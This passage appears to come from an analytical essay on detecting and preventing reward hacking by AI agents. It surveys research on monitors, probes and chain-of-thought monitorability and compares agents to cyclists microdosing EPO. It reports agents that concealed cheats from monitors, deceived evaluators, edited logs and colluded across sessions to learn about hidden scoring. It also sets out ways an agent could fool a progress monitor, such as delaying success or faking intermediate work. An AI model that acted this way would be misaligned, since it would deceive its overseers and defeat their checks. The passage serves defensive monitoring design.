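Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but they also tended to make the model shift its internal activity further to evade the probe. Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged attempts from training without penalizing them. With probes, this prevented the shift in internal activity, but the model still learned cheats that the probe could not recognize from the start. With judges, it brought no benefit.

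Switching to a new monitor afterwards may not help much either. In three runs where the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, three other judges that the model had not been trained against lost between 30% and 34%.

Better design can reduce the problem. In a second task, the model had to write biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. An ordinary judge did nothing to stop this, but a more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier problems, cut the rate of reward hacking by 86 percentage points. But Wong and colleagues conclude that none of their methods fully prevented reward hacking without losing some performance.

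### Flags for review and flags for training

These experiments are a strong argument for using flags only to choose sessions for review. Rejecting one piece of work after review doesn't change the model, so the model can't learn from the rejection what the monitor misses. The model may still adapt if it knows about the monitor, as the ExploitGym agents did after reading about their test.

Review is hard to keep separate from training, because once reviewers confirm a cheat and the developer repairs the loophole, no later attempt can use it. Repairing loopholes is much safer than penalizing cheats, but Baker and colleagues note that it still creates slight pressure toward concealment. They had found no evidence of harm from this. The pressure arises because the developer repairs only the loopholes that the monitor finds, so cheats that the monitor misses keep earning rewards. Reviewing some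 unflagged sessions at random should reduce it, because the developer would then also repair loopholes that the monitor had missed.

The separation can also fail by accident. OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's written reasoning during training, but it discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees that the evidence rules out a huge, easily measured effect, but argues that OpenAI's methods could have missed serious damage. A developer using a jump detector would likewise have to keep its flags out of the reward and out of any process that selects sessions for training.

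Further training can sometimes partly undo concealment. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to hide its coding hacks from a monitor that read its reasoning. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its final answer easier to predict, without showing it the monitor's verdicts. The share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

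Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that concealment can also appear when nobody trains against the reasoning. Using flags only for review therefore removes one cause of concealment but leaves others.

### What pretending costs

One reply to the objection is that faking gradual progress takes effort, but how much depends on what the monitor measures. In the earlier example, an agent succeeded at step 12 of a task that usually takes 60 steps. A detector set to flag the earliest 1% of honest successes would catch it, but the agent could avoid being flagged by waiting until step 15, which takes almost no extra effort.

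A monitor that also checked for intermediate work would be harder to fool. The agent would have to open the relevant files, reproduce the fault and make changes that looked like steps toward a solution. This might still be easy in a small repair. In a large project, where each part has to pass hidden tests, producing convincing intermediate versions could take nearly as much work as doing the job.

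Pretending also requires planning, which a monitor may be able to read. The ExploitGym agents were very open about their deception in their written reasoning. OpenAI says its models' reasoning is generally interpretable and easy to monitor for now, but warns that this may not last. This openness wouldn't help a company that relies on progress curves because it can't see the reasoning.

Measures that the agent can't see, such as the hidden test scores described earlier, are harder to shape because the agent gets no feedback on its performance. They must stay hidden from other agents too. An ExploitGym agent couldn't watch its own scoring, which happened after its session ended. But the agents worked together to get information about the scoring to those still working, and learned the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to help. Keeping a measure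 secret therefore also requires isolating sessions from one another.

The developer can also keep the record where the agent can't change it. Some ExploitGym agents edited or deleted logs within their reach, but this had no effect on the separately kept transcripts that METR read. Other alterations did appear in those transcripts, so separate storage is not enough if false information can enter the record. A progress monitor can avoid relying on the transcript by copying the agent's files to another machine and running the tests there. This would give a true measurement at each point, although an agent could still choose when to put its work into the files.

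### The comparison with low doses

Athletes have faced a similar choice between a large gain that a monitor might detect and a smaller one that it probably won't. Some switched to small, frequent doses of EPO, which barely change the blood values in the athlete's passport. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* reports that the passport identified 91.3% of users in a trial with larger doses. It identified none of the ten athletes who took small doses for eight weeks in an experiment by Ashenden and colleagues, described in *Altitude and Erythropoietin*. Because the experiment had only ten athletes, the true detection rate could be as high as 26%, and no samples were taken after the treatment ended.

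Small doses also limit the benefit of doping, but they still raised the body's total hemoglobin by up to 10%, and a 5% rise is enough to improve performance. Some evidence suggests that closer monitoring has reduced the gains from doping. Puchowicz, Mizelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping*, cite studies in which the speeds of leading professional cyclists declined after 2004 as anti-doping efforts intensified, although other changes in the sport may have contributed.

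Additional measurements can catch some athletes the passport misses. *The use of RNA‐based 5'‐aminolevulinate synthase 2 biomarkers in dried blood spots* describes three genetic markers that each detected more than half of the small doses with a false positive rate below 5%. A monitor could similarly track an agent's hidden test results or intermediate work alongside its visible score.

The limit on the gain applies to agents only in some tasks. An athlete who takes less EPO to avoid detection also benefits less, because the extra red cells both improve performance and change the blood values. But an agent on a pass-or-fail task can spread its cheating over 60 steps and still get full credit, losing only time and computing power.

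The need to avoid attention limits a cheating agent more when its reward grows with the score. In the program-speed tests described earlier, some questionable speedups ran into the hundreds. An agent that kept its speedup to 8 to avoid attention would have given up most of what it could have gained by cheating.
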